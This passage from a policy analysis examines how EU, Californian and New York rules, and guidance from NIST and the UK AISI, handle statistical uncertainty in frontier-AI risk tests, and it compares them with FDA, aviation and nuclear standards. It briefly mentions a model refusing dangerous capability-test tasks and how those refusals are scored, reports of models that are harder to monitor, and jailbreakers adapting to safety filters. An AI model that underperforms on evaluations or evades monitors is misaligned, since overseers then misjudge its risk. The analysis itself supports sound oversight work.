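The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to define measurable tiers of model capability for each main risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The provider then adds a safety margin for uncertainty and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

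The burden of proof is on the provider, which may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. An undecided result therefore doesn't permit a release. The provider has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. However, the provider makes this determination itself, without advance approval from the EU's AI Office. The office receives a report on the model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report.

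The Code requires no confidence level and sets no numerical limit on risk. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for possible errors, including weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around. Risk estimates can be words such as "moderate". The glossary mentions sample size and statistical power, but only as examples of how a provider might show that its tests are sound.

This leaves room for two providers to make opposite decisions on the same data, and both could describe their margins as appropriate. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks and the next tier starts at 40%. A provider that adds one standard error as its margin gets 34.6% and can treat the model as below the tier, while one that uses a 99.9% upper bound gets about 44%, so it can't.

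How a test is scored can matter even more than the margin. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused the dangerous tasks in its capability tests. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If the model in the example above had also refused 20 tasks, this rule would raise its score from 30% to 50%, which is over the tier before adding any margin. Martino Lena considers the rule defensible, but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer and that OpenAI's system card presents it like any technical detail.

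#### Fixing the criteria in advance

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk to accept but must define their criteria beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance when a release decision is due. This protection is limited because a provider could see many of its evaluation results before it has to confirm the criteria. The deadline is two weeks before release, and the Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. A provider can also update the criteria later if it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office.

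The Code also has a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose both models score 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the 95% upper bound on the new model's true lead is 3.6 points. Lowering that bound to one point would take about 13,000 questions, or fewer if both models tend to miss the same ones. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors but gives no figure.

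The Code limits the gradual decline that could follow from comparing each model only with its predecessor. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was released before the Code. A model that took the lighter route therefore shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next one.

#### A possible calibration record

Under the Code, providers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts could produce the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing because, unlike most estimates of catastrophic risk, they can be checked against what happens. If the AI Office kept them and required a stated probability for each range, it could measure how often each provider's ranges contained the actual date. The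 Code also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one factor the safety margin should reflect, so a provider with a record of overconfidence should have to add a wider margin.

Each provider would have few forecasts at first, and providers both define the tiers and determine when a model has reached one. Pooling forecasts from all providers would help with the first problem but not the second.

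#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

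Even an expert verifier would find providers' results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. If one provider reports a 95% bound and another reports "moderate", the EU AI Office can't tell which has the stronger evidence.

### California and New York

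California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition does not specify a probability. Developers set their own capability thresholds and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model.

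The law doesn't require a developer to prove that a model is safe, and it sets no confidence level. Only the developer's own framework determines the consequences of an inconclusive result. But because the developer must comply with that framework, the law can turn a voluntary release gate into a legal duty. If a framework required a 95% upper bound below a threshold, releasing a model that failed that test could be a violation. The state's attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

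This gives developers a reason to write vague gates, which are harder to violate. A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In principle, it could loosen a gate after seeing a bad result, release the model, and publish the change afterwards. The transparency report due at release would limit this, because it must summarise the results of the risk assessment. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

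New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, went further by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given regulators a basis for challenging a release directly, although the act did not define "unreasonable" numerically either. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced most of the text, and the final law closely follows California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, both laws require developers to publish their approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds. Neither law sets the thresholds.

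The amended act differs in giving New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may be able to use these powers, without new legislation, to require sample sizes and uncertainty intervals in developers' reports.

### Official guidance on statistics

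The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more specific statistical advice, but developers don't have to follow it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends reporting measures of uncertainty with test results and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models for the US government and helps write such guidance.

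A NIST report from 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, a distinction that came up earlier with MASK. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, the interval for its accuracy on the fixed questions has zero width, so a developer that doesn't specify which accuracy it is reporting can make its result look conclusive.

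The UK's AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with their developers, but it isn't a regulator and can't block a release. Its open-source testing software, Inspect, can calculate standard errors that account for related questions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes another of the institute's tools, which fits Bayesian models to results grouped by task and by model. This suits expensive agent tests, where evaluators may have only a few attempts at each task. The institute doesn't require a particular confidence level or prescribe what a developer should do with an inconclusive result.

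### Regulators that set numbers

#### A performance goal for a stroke detector

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before they go on sale, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. For some devices, the agency compares test results with a fixed value called a performance goal. Often the lower confidence limit, not just the estimate, has to be above the goal.

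In 2018, the FDA authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that examines brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. Viz.ai tested it on 300 scans, with neuroradiologists providing the correct answers. The goal was 80% for both sensitivity, the share of blocked arteries it detects, and specificity, the share of scans without a blockage that it does not flag. Sensitivity was 87.8%, with a 95% interval of 81.2% to 92.5%, and specificity was 89.6%, with an interval of 83.7% to 93.9%. The device met both goals because both lower limits were above 80%.

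The sensitivity result depended on the number of scans that showed a blockage. The width of the interval implies that roughly 145 of the 300 did. With half as many and the same measured sensitivity, the lower limit would have been about 78% and the result inconclusive. Even with 145, a device whose true sensitivity was 87.8% would have met the goal only about two thirds of the time. The manufacturer bears this risk and can reduce it by paying for a larger study. If a study misses its goal, the FDA can ask for more data or refuse authorisation.

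#### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to aircraft systems. To keep new designs at least that safe, regulators limited the combined rate of such failures to one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

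The aircraft manufacturer bears the burden of proof. It usually calculates the probability from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways they could fail together, because nobody could observe a rate that low in testing. The target is an order of magnitude, and the guidance specifies no confidence level. If the calculation doesn't support the target, the manufacturer has to change the design, perhaps by adding a backup.

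This approach works poorly for software, which doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no available method could demonstrate such a low failure rate. Direct testing would take billions of hours, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Models that extrapolate from the fall in failure rate as programmers fix bugs don't solve the problem, because checking the extrapolation would also take far too much testing.

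Adding a backup program makes a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate only if the two programs fail independently. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, each of which fails about once in 32,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is the target. Testing each program to that level takes about 95,000 hours, which 100 computers could complete in 40 days. But if just 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, the joint failure rate is over 300 times the target. To rule this out, engineers would have to test the pair together for billions of hours. It isn't safe to assume independence without testing, either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures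 were independent.

Regulators responded to this problem by setting the rigour of the development process according to the harm a failure could cause, instead of requiring a failure rate for software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic needs the most extensive reviews and tests. This avoids a failure rate that nobody could defend, but it leaves the software's reliability unknown until it has flown for many years.

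#### Mean or high percentile in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to compare uncertain risk estimates with fixed limits. Analysts at a nuclear plant estimate how often equipment failures and other events could damage the reactor core, and express their uncertainty as a probability distribution. A common guideline is one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. The result can depend on which point of the distribution the NRC compares with the guideline.

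For example, suppose the estimate has a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.3 per 10,000 reactor-years and a 95th percentile of 3. The mean is then 0.8, which is below the guideline, but the 95th percentile is well above it. The NRC generally uses the mean for such comparisons. This fits the expected-loss rule because the mean reflects the whole distribution, including the worst values.

The mean is usually less strict than the 95th percentile, but this reverses when the uncertainty is very large.

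| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 95th percentile |
| 10 | 2.7 | 95th percentile |
| 100 | 50 | 95th percentile |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | Mean |

For a lognormal distribution, the mean equals the 95th percentile when the 95th percentile is about 220 times the median. Estimates of AI catastrophe could easily be that uncertain, and the mean would then depend almost entirely on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence.

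In 2005, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to judge radiation doses in the distant future from a planned waste site at Yucca Mountain by the median of the calculated doses. Its final rule, in 2008, used the mean instead and lowered the proposed dose limit. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how high the upper half of the estimates goes.

The NRC uses high percentiles for a different question, whether emergency cooling would keep the fuel below a temperature limit after a pipe breaks. Its rules require a "high level of probability" that the fuel stays within the limit, which engineers usually interpret as 95% probability with 95% confidence. They can show this by running a computer simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and checking that the highest temperature is below the limit. This is the same 59 as in the conformal bounds above. The method accounts for uncertainty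 about the inputs but not for errors in the simulation.

The operator bears the burden of proof under both approaches. When an estimate of core damage is near the guideline, NRC staff examine the uncertainties more closely and may expect extra safeguards. They also require backup protections whatever the calculated risk, so a favourable mean isn't enough for approval.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

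The FDA's approach transfers best to parts of an AI system that have a narrow job. A stroke detector examines one kind of scan for one kind of problem, so the agency can specify which cases the test should represent. No such set of cases exists for a general-purpose model that people use for everything from homework to chemistry. But a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons also has a narrow job, and a regulator could require the lower confidence limit on its detection rate to exceed a fixed goal.

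The regulator would have to account for attackers who adapt, though. A program that detects 88% of strokes should detect about the same share next year, but a filter that catches 88% of attacks may catch far fewer once attackers share the 12% that work. A single test before release would give a valid interval for the filter's detection rate, but that rate might last only a few weeks. The goal should therefore apply to attacks developed against the current filter, with new tests after release.

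Frequent model releases make large studies harder to use. The trial described earlier, which needs 890 people to rule out a five-point increase in success, could easily take longer than the time between two releases. The FDA partly addresses this problem for devices that change often by letting a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that specifies which changes it will make and how it will test them. An AI regulator could similarly approve a test and its release gate once and apply them to a series of models. The developer would still need a full review when a model gained abilities the test wasn't designed for.

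Heavy use makes common failures easier to measure. A popular chatbot can have more conversations in a day than any airline has flights in a decade, so a staged release can quickly measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But the same volume makes aviation's target less protective. If a model has a billion conversations a day, a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion per conversation would mean an average of one catastrophe a day. An AI regulator would have to set a limit for the whole deployment, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe per year, and calculate the per-conversation limit from that.

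Dividing that limit among routes to harm, as aviation regulators did, would be much harder. Engineers know an aircraft's parts and have decades of data on how they fail, and nuclear analysts can list most of the events that threaten a reactor. AI developers can't yet make such a list with confidence. If a developer limited each of 20 known routes to a 0.05% chance of harm per year, the total would be at most 1%, provided those were the only routes.

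Butler and Finelli's argument about backups applies to AI safeguards. Two filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 attacks will together miss 1 in a million only if their misses are independent, and filters trained on similar data probably miss many of the same attacks. A developer should test the filters together and claim only what that test supports. Aviation also shows that a regulator can require more careful development for more dangerous systems without claiming to know their failure rates. For AI, though, there is much less evidence about which development practices make a system safe.

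AI regulators could adopt the practice, used in nuclear regulation, of reporting both a mean and a high percentile. If both are below the limit, the choice between them doesn't matter. If only one is, the regulator can see that the decision depends on the shape of a distribution, which for AI would come mostly from expert judgement.

### The case for fixed numbers and the case against

Fixed numerical criteria would make rules easier to enforce. The AI Office would struggle to prove that a provider's margin wasn't "appropriate", but could easily check whether a 95% upper bound was below a stated limit. Common criteria would also stop developers from competing by accepting more risk, and would make their results comparable. They would be especially useful when results are inconclusive, because that is when a developer under commercial pressure can most easily persuade itself that the risk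 is acceptable.

Critics reply that AI is changing too fast for fixed safety standards. Martino Lena calls it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for them. Existing thresholds have already caused problems. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models instead of only the most advanced, and asked the Commission to update it.

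Feakins and colleagues object for a different reason. Safety cases come from a tradition of goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets the aim and the developer argues that its particular system meets it. They criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change throughout a system's life. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. A numerical limit could make this worse if developers designed their tests to pass it. But vague criteria don't prevent it either, and may make it harder to detect.

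Barnett and Thiergart would apply the strict standard to the assumptions behind a test, which for high-risk systems would have to hold "with very high probability". They don't give a number for that probability, so reviewers who interpret it differently could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

The objections are strongest against fixed capability thresholds, which can become outdated within a year, and weaker against a fixed error rate. How many false clearances the public should tolerate depends mainly on how bad they would be compared with false holds, and a new model or benchmark doesn't change that much. Developers shouldn't set this rate alone, since they gain from a release while other people bear much of the harm. A regulator could therefore set the error rate for each class of harm, say 5% for moderate harms and 1% for severe ones, and let developers propose the thresholds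 and tests. Before testing, developers would have to register the error rate, thresholds and tests, along with what they will do if the result is undecided.

This would cost little where developers already run large automated tests. It would cost more for human trials, and for some harms no feasible test could meet the required error rate. In those cases, the rule should let a developer add safeguards as if the model were over the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A fixed error rate also wouldn't stop a developer from choosing an unrepresentative test. Martino Lena's proposal would help with that by having the AI Office list the points where developers have to make value judgements, such as how to score refusals, and requiring developers to disclose and explain their choice at each one.
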